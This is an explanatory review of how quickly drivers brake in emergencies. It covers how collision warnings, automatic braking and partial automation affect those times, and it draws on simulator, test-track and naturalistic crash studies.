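# Driver response to collision warnings and automation: does automation complacency slow emergency braking?

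## What happens between a hazard and the brake?

Most new cars carry equipment that monitors the road ahead. The simplest sounds an alarm when a crash looks likely, and others brake, hold a gap to the car in front or steer along the lane. Automatic brakes are now close to universal in the United States, where 20 manufacturers fit them to nearly every vehicle up to 10,000 pounds that they sell, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a notice from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

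Collision warnings and automatic braking might undo part of their own benefit. A warning is meant to make the driver brake sooner, but a driver who has learned that a chime comes before every danger has less reason to keep looking for danger and may start to wait for the chime. The worry is greater with a car that nearly always brakes by itself, because its driver may go months without needing to intervene. Whether drivers behave this way, and how much it delays them in an emergency, depends on what happens in the second or two before the brakes take effect.

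### From looking to braking

Brake response time is the time from when a hazard or warning appears until the driver brakes. Several things must happen in that time, mostly one after another.

The driver has to be looking toward the hazard. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (Paula, Bauder and colleagues, 2023) describes the response sequence that courts and crash investigators use, which assumes the hazard is already in the centre of the driver's vision. If the driver is reading a navigation screen instead, the time left in that glance must be added to every figure below.

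Next the driver has to recognise the hazard. A stopped car is hard to recognise from far away because it looks much like a moving one. The main clue is looming, the growth of an obstacle's image in the driver's eye as the gap closes, which becomes noticeable only late in the approach. Halving the distance quadruples the rate of growth, so the image of a car 1.8 m wide, approached at 100 km/h, widens by about 0.3 degrees per second at 100 m and by more than 1 degree per second at 50 m. Recognition also depends on expectancy, which is how far the driver anticipates a hazard, its timing and the response it will need. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, covers both factors in a crash on a lit, nearly empty Texas highway. The investigators concluded that looming would have been the main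 sign that the car ahead was stationary, and that drivers at that hour would not have expected a stationary car.

The driver then decides whether to brake, steer, do both or do neither. Paula and colleagues cite pooled results in which this decision takes 0.45 s on average, and between 0.22 and 0.58 s for nearly all drivers. These times are counted from the point at which the driver must have recognised the danger.

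The driver's foot then moves from the accelerator to the brake pedal, which usually takes 0.15 to 0.3 s. The car doesn't brake hard until the pedal has gone down and the brakes have built up force. In *Driver Reaction Time*, a guide for people who reconstruct crashes, Green allows 0.3 s for this second step in an emergency, but adds that recent data suggest it takes longer. At 100 km/h, a car covers more than 8 m in 0.3 s.

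Moving the foot to the brake and building up braking force take little time, and that time varies little in a real emergency. If one driver takes 2.5 s to brake and another takes 1 s, most of the difference probably comes from the earlier stages of looking, recognising and deciding. A warning can shorten those stages, but they would also suffer if drivers came to rely on it.

### Where the clock starts and stops

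Researchers time different parts of this sequence, and their choice can change the measured response time by more than the effects they are looking for.

Measured response time depends on whether timing ends when the driver releases the accelerator or when the driver applies the brake. Coley, Wesley and colleagues (2008), in *Driver reaction times to familiar but unexpected events*, reported several trials in the driving simulator at TRL, a British transport research laboratory. In one trial, a car left the motorway and hit the support of an overhead gantry, which partly collapsed 150 or 200 m in front of the driver. Drivers released the accelerator after 0.63 s on average and applied the brake after 1.53 s. The two averages come from slightly different sets of drivers, since 21 of the 24 released the accelerator and 20 braked. Even so, the gap of about 0.9 s is far longer than a foot needs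 to change pedals. With that much road left, drivers seem to have lifted off first and decided what to do afterwards. Timing only the accelerator release would have given less than half the response time for the same event.

The start of a response time is harder to identify than the end. In another of the TRL trials, drivers came round a gentle bend on a rural road and found an unlit car parked against the kerb. They braked 3.52 s after the car first became visible. It was then 203 m away, and a parked car at that distance is not yet an emergency, so the figure does not show that drivers reacted very slowly. A more useful measure would be how long they took to brake once the car had become a hazard to them, but no instrument records that moment. Green considers exact response times in real crashes almost always impossible to establish, partly because nobody can tell when to start timing.

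Coley and colleagues also had pedestrians and cars emerge into the driver's path, and measured response time from when the hazard entered the road. In 24% of cases the driver was already braking by then. They excluded these cases from the analysis, so the averages omit some of the most alert responses.

Measuring response time from the warning can hide a driver's reliance on it. Suppose a warning is set to sound 1.5 s after a hazard appears. An attentive driver brakes 1.2 s after the hazard appears, before any warning, while a driver who has got used to waiting for the warning brakes 0.8 s after it sounds. Measured from the warning, the waiting driver seems to respond quickly and the attentive driver has no response time. But the waiting driver took 2.3 s to brake after the hazard appeared, almost twice as long as the attentive driver.

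The start of braking has more than one definition. The US safety standard for automatic brakes, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), counts a press of the brake pedal from the moment the force on it reaches 11 newtons. It counts the car's own automatic braking from a deceleration of 0.15 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity, and braking by the car in front from 0.05 g. Methods also vary in research on recorded everyday driving. Liu, Engström and Markkula, in *Automated Brake Onset Detection in Naturalistic Driving Data*, note that existing studies take the start of the response either from pedal signals or from people who mark up the recordings by hand. The engineering standards body SAE International publishes common definitions so that results can be compared, most recently in *Operational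 Definitions of Driving Performance Measures and Statistics* (2023), but much of the literature is older than any such agreement.

A 0.3 s difference between two studies may reflect only when each study started and stopped timing. It is much better evidence of a real difference in drivers' responses if it appears between two groups in the same study who faced the same hazard and were timed the same way.

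### What each system does, and what it leaves to the driver

A forward collision warning alerts the driver to a likely crash ahead but does not brake. Under the US standard, it must combine a sound with a red symbol close to the driver's line of sight. At best, it brings the driver's eyes back to the road and helps them recognize the hazard sooner. The driver still has to decide to brake, move a foot to the pedal and press hard enough.

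Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver has not braked or has braked too gently. It acts late because designers want to avoid hard braking for a hazard that isn't there, which is itself dangerous. The driver still does all the ordinary driving, including the early, mild braking that stops emergencies from developing. The US standard applies to vehicles built from September 2029, though *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that the regulator has proposed moving that date to September 2031.

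Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and keeps a set gap to the vehicle ahead, while the driver steers. It brakes often in normal traffic, which makes it easy to mistake for a safety system. But Ford designed the version in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E so that, above 65 mph (105 km/h), it would not slow for a stationary vehicle, meaning one that the sensors have never detected moving. At long range the sensors cannot always distinguish a stopped car from a sign or a bridge, and Ford wanted to avoid unnecessary sudden braking. The NTSB points out that the owner's manual did not specifically mention this limit. A driver who had watched the car slow smoothly behind hundreds of moving vehicles had no obvious way to discover it.

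With partial automation, the car steers as well as controlling its speed, but the driver must supervise at all times. Some versions let drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved roads and have a driver monitoring system, which uses sensors to estimate whether the driver is attentive, usually from gaze, head position or hands on the wheel. The driver has very little to do with hands or feet but is still responsible for noticing whatever the car misses.

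Engineers and regulators classify these systems using the levels defined in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Levels 1 to 3 are relevant here. The table is based on a summary chart by SAE International (2022).

| Level | What the car does | What the person in the driver's seat must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving and supervise constantly |
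| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Supervise constantly, and steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it |
| 3, conditional automation | Drives under limited conditions | Drive when the car requests it |

Adaptive cruise control on its own is Level 1. Collision warnings and automatic emergency braking have no level, because they act only briefly and don't change the driver's role.

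An automation level describes what the driver and the car are each supposed to do. It doesn't measure how capable the car is or how people behave in it. DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* describes a Level 2 Mercedes system that can take a car through city streets from the start of a trip to its destination. By the terms of PAVE's public-education handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), people using such a system are driving even with their feet off the pedals. Someone who stops watching the road under adaptive cruise control is likewise still the driver, but is neglecting that role.

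The important difference is therefore between Level 2 and Level 3. A Level 3 car must issue a takeover request, a signal telling the driver to resume control. A Level 2 car may issue one, but its driver cannot count on it. A silent failure occurs when the automation does not handle a hazard and gives no alert. The failure of the Mach-E's cruise control to respond to a stopped car at 70 mph would be one unless another system in the car alerted the driver. Some alerts come too late to make much difference. Before their simulator study, Paula and colleagues tested a Volkswagen and a Tesla on a winding country road with partial automation on. In tight curves, the message to take over the steering appeared only after the car had crossed the centre line.

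Automation complacency would cause harm during silent failures. A complacent driver monitors an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants, and so notices its failures late or misses them. The NTSB calls nearly the same thing overreliance, and researchers disagree about how to distinguish either from reasonable trust in a system that works.

### A stopped car at 100 km/h

Time to collision is the distance to an obstacle divided by the closing speed. If the obstacle is stationary, the closing speed is the car's own speed.

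A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a constant deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. Dividing that distance by *v* gives *v*/(2*a*), the time to collision at which full braking must begin for the car to stop just short of the obstacle. At 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) and a firm 8 m/s², the distance is about 48 m and the time to collision is about 1.7 s.

If the same driver brakes half a second later, the car travels another 13.9 m at full speed and has that much less distance in which to brake. A braking car loses more speed per metre as it slows, so losing the final metres greatly raises the impact speed. For a delay *t*, the speed at impact is the square root of 2*avt*, which is 14.9 m/s, or about 54 km/h, for half a second. Because of the square root, even a tenth of a second's delay gives an impact at 24 km/h, while a full second gives 76 km/h.

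The brakes have to engage before the time to collision falls below 1.7 s. The driver takes 1.5 s to get a foot onto the pedal and the brakes take another 0.3 s to engage, so the driver has to notice the hazard at a time to collision of about 3.5 s. The stopped car is then 98 m away, and its image is growing by only about 0.3 degrees per second.

The US standard for automatic emergency braking requires a car to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle without the driver's help at test speeds up to 80 km/h. In the tests that reach 100 km/h, the brake pedal is pressed 1.0 s after the warning starts, to simulate a driver's response. If adaptive cruise control is on, the car may pass the test without giving a warning. Above 100 km/h, the automatic brakes must still come on, up to 145 km/h, but the standard does not specify how much they must slow the car.

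Braking late is still far better than not braking. The NTSB cites an estimate that a rear-end collision at 74 mph (119 km/h) has a 76% chance of causing serious or fatal injury, against less than 1% at 39 mph (63 km/h). By that estimate, if a driver travelling at 100 km/h braked half a second late, people would usually survive without serious injury because the car would still slow down before impact. A driver who never looks up hits the obstacle at the full 100 km/h unless the car brakes by itself.

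## How much does expecting a hazard speed up braking?

The usual estimate is that a driver who is ready to brake responds about twice as fast as one who is not. It comes from Green's *How long does it take to stop?* (2000), which reviewed many earlier experiments and gave typical brake response times for three levels of expectancy. Green's later guide, *Driver Reaction Time*, also splits each time into mental processing and foot movement.

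| Event | Noticing and deciding | Moving the foot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected: the driver knows that braking is likely to be necessary | 0.5 s | 0.2 s | 0.7 s |
| Unexpected but common: the brake lights of the car ahead come on | just over 1 s | 0.2 s | 1.25 s |
| Surprise: a pedestrian or car crosses the road close ahead | 1.2 s | 0.3 s | 1.5 s |

Nearly all of the extra time is mental work. According to Green, a surprised driver has to make sense of an unfamiliar scene and may have to choose between braking and steering. Drivers also tend to hesitate when someone else breaks the rules of the road, because they expect that person to stop. In the earlier example of a car braking from 100 km/h, a driver who would have stopped just short of the obstacle would hit it at about 68 km/h if they braked 0.8 s later, which is the difference between the first row and the last.

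### Surprising drivers on purpose

Green's three classes combine experiments with different drivers, roads and hazards. Testing the same drivers with both expected and unexpected signals isolates the effect of expectancy better. Johansson and Rumar (1965), in *Driver's brake-reaction times*, had five drivers brake to a signal several times when they expected it and several times when they did not. The researchers divided the surprise times by the expected times to get a correction factor.

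Johansson and Rumar then applied the factor to a much larger group, 321 drivers who knew that a signal would come within the next 10 km. According to a Danish literature review, Trafitec's *Reaktionstid med fokus paa aeldre trafikanter* (2023), police stopped these drivers on the road, the signal was a horn, and reaction time was measured from the start of the horn until the brake lights came on. The corrected median reaction time was 0.9 s, and they estimated that a quarter of drivers would need more than 1.2 s.

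Five people are a weak basis for a correction factor. The drivers were also responding to a horn, so they did not have to recognise an obstacle or choose a response, which account for much of the delay with a real hazard. The 0.9 s is therefore probably close to the fastest that surprised drivers can react.

Fambro and colleagues later reported four braking studies for highway designers in *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations* (1998), some under controlled conditions and some on open roads. Drivers who met an unexpected object took about 1.1 s on average to respond, and 95% responded within 2.0 s, which is less than the 2.5 s that US highway designers allow. The average is also shorter than Green's 1.5 s for surprises, but Green's figure is for hazards that enter from the side. Green subtracts a few tenths of a second for obstacles straight ahead.

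Surprise wears off quickly when a hazard is repeated. In a Canadian simulator study, 52 drivers each met three conflicts in which another car turned into their path at an intersection. Response times and collision rates changed significantly with repetition because the drivers had started to anticipate the conflict. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) therefore used only each driver's first response in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. Collision-warning experiments that repeat an event have the same problem.

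### Urgent hazards get faster responses

Summala objected that Green's typical times mixed situations that differed in urgency. Summala noted that drivers who are not forewarned take 1.0 to 1.3 s on average to brake for an obstacle when a collision is about 4 s away. Drivers already close to the stop line when a traffic light turns yellow typically respond in less than 1 s, although Green's figure for such common signals is 1.25 s.

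Later evidence strongly favours Summala on this point. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) cites pooled results from experiments in which the car ahead braked. Average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 s, and the time gap between the two cars when the car ahead began to brake accounted for 88% of the variation between studies.

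They also compared four simulator studies, using only each driver's first event so that all the drivers were surprised. The fastest group, ten drivers travelling at 80 km/h, responded in 1.04 s on average. The car 1.3 s ahead of them was already 32 km/h slower when it braked hard. The slowest group, eight drivers following at 90 km/h with a gap of 2.5 s, took 3.16 s, although the car ahead braked almost as hard. The difference is more than twice the 0.8 s between Green's fastest and slowest classes, and expectancy can hardly explain it because none of these drivers expected the event.

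Green now rejects the idea of a standard reaction time and says that people generally brake faster when the danger is more urgent. But a driver who could escape only by swerving into the oncoming lane may take a very long time to respond, because swerving and staying in the lane are both dangerous.

### Braking in real crashes and near-crashes

In *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016) raised the more basic objection that in a surprise emergency there may be no single event to which the driver reacts, and so no response time in the usual sense.

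The researchers used recordings of 116 rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes from ordinary driving, mostly in the United States and some in Africa, by drivers of cars, trucks and buses. For each event, they measured the width of the vehicle ahead in the video and calculated its looming, which is how fast the image widens as a proportion of its current width. An image widening by a fifth of its width every second has a looming of 0.2 per second. At a constant closing speed, looming is roughly one divided by the time to collision, so 0.2 per second means that about 5 s remain.

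In 142 of the events that Markkula and colleagues could analyse, the driver had been looking away and looked back when looming was already at 0.2 per second or more. All but one of these drivers started braking within a second, and the average was 0.42 s. These times are very short for people who had just looked back at the road. The researchers suggest that some drivers may have noticed the looming in their peripheral vision and begun to move before their eyes returned to the road.

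In another 122 events, the driver was watching when looming passed 0.2 per second. Two thirds of these drivers braked within the next second, 16% had already braked, and 18% took longer.

Brake lights were a much poorer guide to when drivers would brake. In 59% of the events, the lights of the vehicle ahead were on for the whole period analysed, and in 7% they were off throughout. When the lights came on while the driver was watching, the driver braked more than a second later in over half the cases, and five or six seconds later in some. Markkula and colleagues think these drivers responded fairly quickly to looming that built up late, although they would appear very slow if timed from the brake lights. On this view, Green's 1.5 s mainly measures how long a typical surprise takes to become obvious.

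The recordings may leave out some drivers who braked early, because they avoided the danger so easily that the event never counted as a near-crash. Markkula and colleagues discuss this important limitation but doubt that it explains their results, partly because so many drivers braked soon after the same level of looming. They also used the pattern to predict average response times in four simulator studies, where no such selection could occur, and it accounted for 73% of the variation. Four averages are not many, but none of these data had been used to derive the pattern.

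Selection bias is a bigger problem for estimating how much expectancy helps. Drivers who see a queue forming and lift off the accelerator early gain the most from anticipation, but they are also the least likely to appear in a collection of crashes and near-crashes, so the recordings show how people brake once anticipation has failed.

Even so, Markkula and colleagues report what they call anecdotal evidence that expectancy affected braking. When a driver was watching the road and still braked very late, the video often showed an event that strongly violated normal expectations. In one example, a slow vehicle signalled that it was leaving the motorway but then stopped in its lane.

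### A running total of looming

Markkula had proposed an explanation for such patterns in 2014. It borrows from psychology the idea of an evidence-accumulation model, in which a person acts once enough evidence has built up. Markkula's first version added up looming itself, whereas several later versions add up only the looming that the driver did not predict. They work as follows:

1. The driver predicts how the image of the vehicle ahead will change. No conscious thought is necessary. In steady traffic, the prediction is that the image will barely grow.
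2. Any looming beyond the prediction adds to a running total. A small excess adds to it slowly and a large one adds to it fast.
3. Older evidence gradually leaks out of the total, and random activity in the brain pushes it up or down. The same driver therefore won't always brake at the same moment in the same situation.
4. The driver starts to brake when the total reaches a threshold.

In symbols, d*A*/d*t* = *k*(*L* − *P*) − *λA* + noise. Here *A* is the running total, *L* is the looming the driver sees, *P* is the looming the driver predicted, *k* is the weight given to the excess (*L* − *P*), and *λ* is the rate at which old evidence decays.

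Suppose, with illustrative numbers rather than experimental ones, that a driver approaches a stopped car at constant speed and first sees it at a time to collision of 6 s. There is no leak or noise, *k* is 1 and the threshold is 0.4. Looming is then one divided by the time to collision, so it starts at 0.17 per second and rises. For a driver who predicts no looming, the total is 0.09 after 0.5 s, 0.18 after 1 s, 0.29 after 1.5 s and just over 0.4 after 2 s, when the driver decides to brake.

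If a van hides the stopped car until the time to collision is 3 s, looming starts at 0.33 per second and the same driver reaches the threshold after 1 s.

Expectancy can shorten or lengthen these times. A driver who has noticed trouble further ahead may start with a total of 0.2, halfway to the threshold, and so brake sooner. Another driver may see an indicator flashing on the stopped car, assume it is about to turn off, and expect to close in on it for a while. If that driver predicts a looming of 0.1 per second, only looming above that rate adds to the total, so braking starts later.

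| Driver | Time to decide, first seen at 6 s | Time to decide, first seen at 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared to brake (total starts at 0.2) | 1.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Expects nothing unusual | 2.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Expects the gap to close (predicts 0.1 per second) | 3.0 s | 1.2 s |

The driver who expects the gap to close is the last to decide to brake, even when watching the road the whole time. Researchers have applied the same reasoning to drivers who expect cruise control to slow the car and then see that it doesn't. Being prepared saves 0.9 s in the slow event but less than 0.5 s in the fast one, so the benefit depends on urgency. An unprepared driver in the fast event decides slightly sooner than a prepared driver in the slow one.

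### How good is the evidence for these models?

*Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 publications that apply accumulation models to traffic. Seven compared these models with the simpler idea that people act as soon as a cue reaches a fixed level. Five favoured accumulation, one found a partial improvement and one favoured the fixed level. The support is narrower than it looks, because several of the publications share data or authors, and 23 of the 28 share an author with the review.

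Accumulation models also fit braking imperfectly. Markkula's 2014 model reproduced braking behind slowing vehicles but predicted braking too early behind stationary ones. In another comparison, a regression model predicted brake timing better than an accumulation model did. Evidence from real emergencies supports the theory only indirectly, because Markkula and colleagues compared the theory with their crash data but did not fit an accumulation model to the data.

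Different versions of the model can produce the same effect of expectancy on braking. When braking is the only response in the model, starting the total closer to the threshold gives the same times as lowering the threshold. Expectancy might also change how strongly each bit of looming counts. Brake response times alone are often not enough to tell which of these happened, so the first row of the example is one of several ways to represent a prepared driver.

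The broader claim, that response time depends on how quickly evidence contradicts what the driver expected, has better support. Engström and colleagues, in work from the self-driving car company Waymo, tested it on 36 crashes and near-crashes in which an unimpaired driver was watching the road. They started timing at the first evidence that should have surprised the driver, an approach that *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) also describes. Brake lights counted as such evidence if the road ahead looked clear, but not if the car ahead was approaching a red light. They then measured the time from the first surprising evidence until the closing gap was unmistakable.

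The fitted line gives a response time of 0.63 s if the danger was unmistakable at once, plus 0.47 s for each second it took to become clear. The correlation was 0.55, so this delay accounted for about 30% of the variation in response times between events. Much of the rest may reflect differences between drivers, or errors by the people who judged from video when a driver should have been surprised.

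Schumann and colleagues built a simulated driver that predicts what other vehicles will do, assumes at first that they will obey the rules, and changes its plan when enough surprise has accumulated. In one run at 54 km/h, the car 1.5 s ahead braked suddenly. The simulated driver took 0.6 s to perceive the braking, another 0.6 s to accumulate enough surprise, and 0.2 s to change pedals, or 1.4 s in total. Over many runs, response times grew with the gap between the cars, much as they do in people. The researchers had adjusted the model by hand to match human data on this scenario, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

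Some drivers take several seconds to respond because they cannot yet tell which action is safe, and this delay can be mistaken for inattention. In the driving-simulator study *Looking for an out* (Johnson, Engström and colleagues, 2025), an oncoming car swerved towards the participants, who generally braked or steered 3.5 to 4.5 s after the swerve began. Early on, they could not tell whether the car would return to its lane or which side would be safe. When it headed straight at them and left no clear escape route, most of them crashed. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) describes the usual sequence in such conflicts as stimulus, wait and response.

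### Comparing drivers across studies

If drivers in one experiment brake after 2.5 s with automation on, and drivers in another brake after 1.2 s without it, complacency may not explain the difference. If the first group had a longer gap to the car ahead, or that car braked more gently, they might have taken just as long without automation. Automation can itself lengthen the gap, because a driver may set adaptive cruise control to follow at a long distance. That driver will see looming build up more slowly when the car ahead brakes, and may respond later without being any less alert.

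A fair comparison must therefore match the speed and the gap as well as the hazard and the timing. Where that isn't possible, as in recordings of everyday driving, researchers can compare how much looming had built up when each driver acted. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) applies this approach to assisted driving and reports that drivers were more likely to take over when looming exceeded what a model of manual driving predicts.

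Even a well-matched comparison may hold only at the urgency tested. Markkula and colleagues point out that the effects of both mental distraction and collision warnings on response time have varied with the urgency of the event. An experiment in which a car brakes hard at close range could miss complacency, because the strong looming would prompt almost any driver to brake quickly. In a slower event, such as the approach to a stopped car on an open road, a driver's habit of waiting for their own car to act would have more time to delay braking.

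## Do collision warnings still help when the hazard is a surprise?

An early warning can prevent most of the rear-end crashes that distracted drivers would otherwise have, at least in a simulator. In the best-known study, *Collision warning timing, driver distraction, and driver response* (Lee, McGehee and colleagues, 2002), early warnings reduced the number of collisions by 80.7% and late warnings by 50.0%, compared with no warning. If severity is proportional to kinetic energy, early warnings reduced it by 96.5% and late warnings by 87.5%.

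Warned drivers responded faster than unwarned drivers because they released the accelerator sooner. They did not then move to the brake pedal any faster or brake any harder.

A warning could have this effect by drawing the driver's eyes back to the road, so that the driver recognises the hazard and brakes as usual. Alternatively, the driver may have learned to brake at the sound without checking the road first. A prompt to look up can help anyone who is looking away, even the first time they hear it. A learned braking response could also help someone who is already watching the road, but it takes practice, and real emergency warnings are rare in ordinary driving. It also seems more likely to lead to complacency, because a driver who brakes at a sound may come to wait for it.

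### Why repeating the emergency inflates the benefit

In many warning experiments, the car ahead brakes hard several times for the same driver. This yields more data from each participant, but only the first event is a surprise.

Aust, Engström and Viström (2013), in *Effects of forward collision warning and repeated event exposure on emergency braking*, tested how much surprise matters. In a moving-base simulator, drivers with and without a forward collision warning followed a car that braked, creating a risk of collision, and then met the same event again. The researchers also varied the time gap to the car ahead when it began to brake.

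The warning had no detectable effect the first time the event occurred, but a strong effect when it was repeated. Aust and colleagues think that drivers at first braked in response to the situation as it developed (a closed-loop strategy), and that with repetition the warned drivers began braking in direct response to the warning (an open-loop strategy).

The effect of the starting gap supports this interpretation. The gap strongly affected response times when drivers reacted to the situation itself, but no longer did so when they braked in response to the warning. Drivers need longer to judge how fast a gap is closing when it closes slowly, and braking at a sound does not require that judgment.

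The accumulation model shows how large the difference could be. In the earlier example, an unprepared driver took 2.0 s to decide to brake in the slow event and 1.0 s in the urgent one. If a warning sounds as the stopped car comes into view and lets a practised driver notice and decide in 0.5 s, Green's figure for an expected event, it saves 1.5 s in the slow event and 0.5 s in the urgent one. A driver who is already watching the road and doesn't yet associate the sound with braking might save no time in either.

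Averaging over repeated events can therefore be badly misleading. If a warning saved no time on the first exposure and one second on each of the next five, the average saving would be 0.83 s. But for a driver who meets a real emergency only once in several years, each one is close to a first exposure.

To keep the hazard a surprise, researchers can expose each driver to it only once. Every measurement then needs a new participant, so the groups tend to be small. *Trends in Driver Response to Forward Collision Warning* (2024) describes three simulator studies that used this design, with 16 drivers in each group and a single threat after 15 minutes of night driving.

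Repeated exposure is also a problem when reviewers pool published results. The consultancy Exponent (2024) announced a review by its staff, *Looking Back on Forward Collision Warnings*, that covers response times to collision warnings and the factors that affect them. A pooled response time applies to surprised drivers only if the reviewers separate first exposures from later ones.

### The same alerts with and without practice

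Forkenbrock, Snyder and colleagues (2011) measured both kinds of response with the same alerts in the same car. They reported the results in *A Test Track Protocol for Assessing Forward Collision Warning Driver-Vehicle Interface Effectiveness*, a study for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

In a preliminary test, eight people from the agency's research centre sat in the parked car and watched a monitor off to one side. They were told to brake as soon as they noticed an alert, and each received 92 alerts. On average, they pressed the brake 0.53 s after a motorised pretensioner tugged the seat belt and 0.75 s after a series of beeps.

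Members of the public then drove the car on a test track. Each faced one emergency, and nobody had told them about the warnings. Those who braked took an average of 1.44 s to do so after the belt tug and 1.60 s after the beeps, more than twice as long as in the parked car.

The comparison is rough because the people in the parked car had no traffic to check and nothing to decide, and they could still see the area ahead in their peripheral vision. Even so, about half a second is a good estimate of how fast a purely practised response to the belt can be, and the surprised drivers on the track took much longer.

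### When the driver is looking away

The track experiment is unusually informative because cameras recorded when each driver looked back at the road, so response time can be divided into the time before the driver looked up and the time after.

The 64 drivers, aged 25 to 55, believed the study was about using an electronic device while keeping a steady distance from another car. They followed that car at 35 mph (56 km/h), about 34 m behind. They had to turn once on each pass of the track towards a display beside the passenger headrest and memorise five digits, each shown for less than half a second. They earned money for every digit they recalled.

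On the fourth pass, while the driver was reading the digits, the car ahead swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary, full-size inflatable car. One group of eight drivers received no warning. Seven other groups were warned at a time to collision of about 2.1 s, by flashing lights reflected in the windscreen, beeps, a seat belt tug or some combination of them.

The lights did not affect when drivers looked up, presumably because drivers couldn't see them while facing the passenger seat. Forkenbrock and colleagues therefore combined the groups that differed only in whether they had the lights. For drivers who got no warning, times are measured from when one would have sounded.

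| Warning (with or without lights) | Warning to eyes on road | Eyes on road to brake | Warning to brake | Avoided the crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.44 s | 0.48 s | 1.89 s | 0 of 16 |
| Beeps | 1.11 s | 0.42 s | 1.52 s | 2 of 16 |
| Belt | 0.89 s | 0.48 s | 1.30 s | 8 of 16 |
| Belt and beeps | 0.71 s | 0.48 s | 1.18 s | 7 of 16 |

The first two times don't add up exactly to the third because some drivers never braked.

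Nearly all the benefit came from drivers looking up sooner. Drivers who got a belt alert, with or without beeps, looked back at the road significantly earlier than drivers who got no warning. Beeps alone also seemed to help, but the difference was not significant under the strict threshold the researchers used for multiple comparisons. Once drivers were looking at the road, the type of warning made no significant difference to how soon they released the accelerator, braked or steered, how hard they pressed the brake, or how far they turned the wheel.

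Drivers who braked did so an average of 0.46 s after looking up. Markkula and colleagues found almost the same figure, 0.42 s, in real crashes and near-crashes where the driver looked back at an obstacle that was already looming fast. In both cases, drivers seem to have needed only a glance at the hazard before braking.

Four drivers may have started to respond to the warning itself, because they lifted their foot from the accelerator before looking back at the road. Three did so after a belt alert and one after beeps. But nobody braked until at least 0.27 s after looking up.

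Drivers differed greatly in how quickly they looked up, which the average times don't show. Among those who received a belt alert without beeps, the eight women looked up after 0.55 s on average and the eight men after 1.23 s. These groups are too small to establish that men and women generally differ, but the results suggest that the same belt tug can work very well for one driver and hardly at all for another.

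### Why half of the best-warned drivers still crashed

Drivers crashed in 17 of the 32 trials with a belt alert (53.1%) and in 30 of the 32 without one (93.8%). The alert therefore helped a great deal, but it did not prevent enough crashes to be a good last defence.

The researchers judged from the videos that the driver probably had not responded to the warning in 11 of the 17 belt-alert crashes. Some of these drivers may have felt the tug but kept reading, because looking up early meant giving up digits worth $2.50 each. A driver on an ordinary road might look away from a navigation screen more readily, though people also have their own reasons to finish reading a message.

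In the other six crashes, the driver responded, but too late or not effectively enough. One driver recognised that the obstacle was artificial and eased off the brake.

Timing explains much of this. To stop short of the obstacle from 56 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² must be braking fully by a time to collision of about 1.0 s. The warning came at 2.1 s, which left about 1.1 s for the driver to look up, decide and press the pedal, and for the brakes to build up force. Even the drivers who got both the belt and the beeps took 1.18 s on average to reach the pedal. All but one of the 17 drivers who avoided the inflatable car also steered, though two of them barely turned the wheel.

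These results fit the difference Lee and colleagues found between early and late warnings. A warning at 2.1 s can quickly bring a driver's eyes back to the road but still leave too little time to stop, though it may reduce the impact speed. Across all the trials, drivers with a belt alert slowed by 11.5 mph (19 km/h) on average, compared with 4.3 mph (7 km/h) for drivers without one.

Some tests in the US standard for automatic emergency braking allow 1.0 s for the driver to respond to a warning. That looks optimistic for a driver who is turned away from the road and doesn't know the warning. In this experiment, the beeps with the windscreen lights were the closest match to the warning that the standard requires, and the seven drivers who braked after that combination took 1.44 s on average.

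### Truck drivers by day and night

Professional drivers whose eyes are off the road also respond sooner when they get a warning. Tidwell, Soccolich and Hanowski (2026), in *Evaluation of Heavy-Vehicle Collision Warning Interfaces*, tested 59 truck drivers on a closed highway in Virginia. The drivers drove a heavy truck with an empty trailer at 45 mph (72 km/h). As in the car study, nobody had told them that the vehicle had a warning system.

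On the last of six runs, an experimenter asked the driver for a red pen from a cup holder behind and beside the seat. There was no red pen, so the driver kept searching while the car ahead braked at 0.6 g. The warning, a series of tones with a red icon on the instrument panel, started at a time to collision of 3.0 s. For drivers without a warning, the researchers started timing at the same point.

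| | Accelerator released | Brake pressed |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0.54 s | 1.13 s |
| No warning | 0.87 s | 1.47 s |

Warned drivers braked 0.34 s sooner than unwarned drivers, a difference of about 7 m of travel at that speed. They released the accelerator 0.33 s sooner, and both groups then took about 0.6 s to reach the brake, so the warning again shortened only the time before drivers released the accelerator.

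About 90% of the warned drivers looked at the road first, and the rest seem to have looked first at the icon. When Tidwell and colleagues delayed the icon by one second, every driver looked at the road first, but they did not brake any sooner. With or without the delay, nobody appears to have lifted off the accelerator before looking at the road or the icon.

The warning seems to work in the dark as well as in daylight. During the day, drivers with the undelayed icon braked after 1.41 s on average, compared with 1.72 s for drivers without a warning. At night, the averages were 0.78 s and 1.22 s. The differences between day and night among warned drivers were not statistically significant. Each of these groups had ten drivers, and the daytime data came from an earlier experiment, so the apparent advantage at night may well be due to chance.

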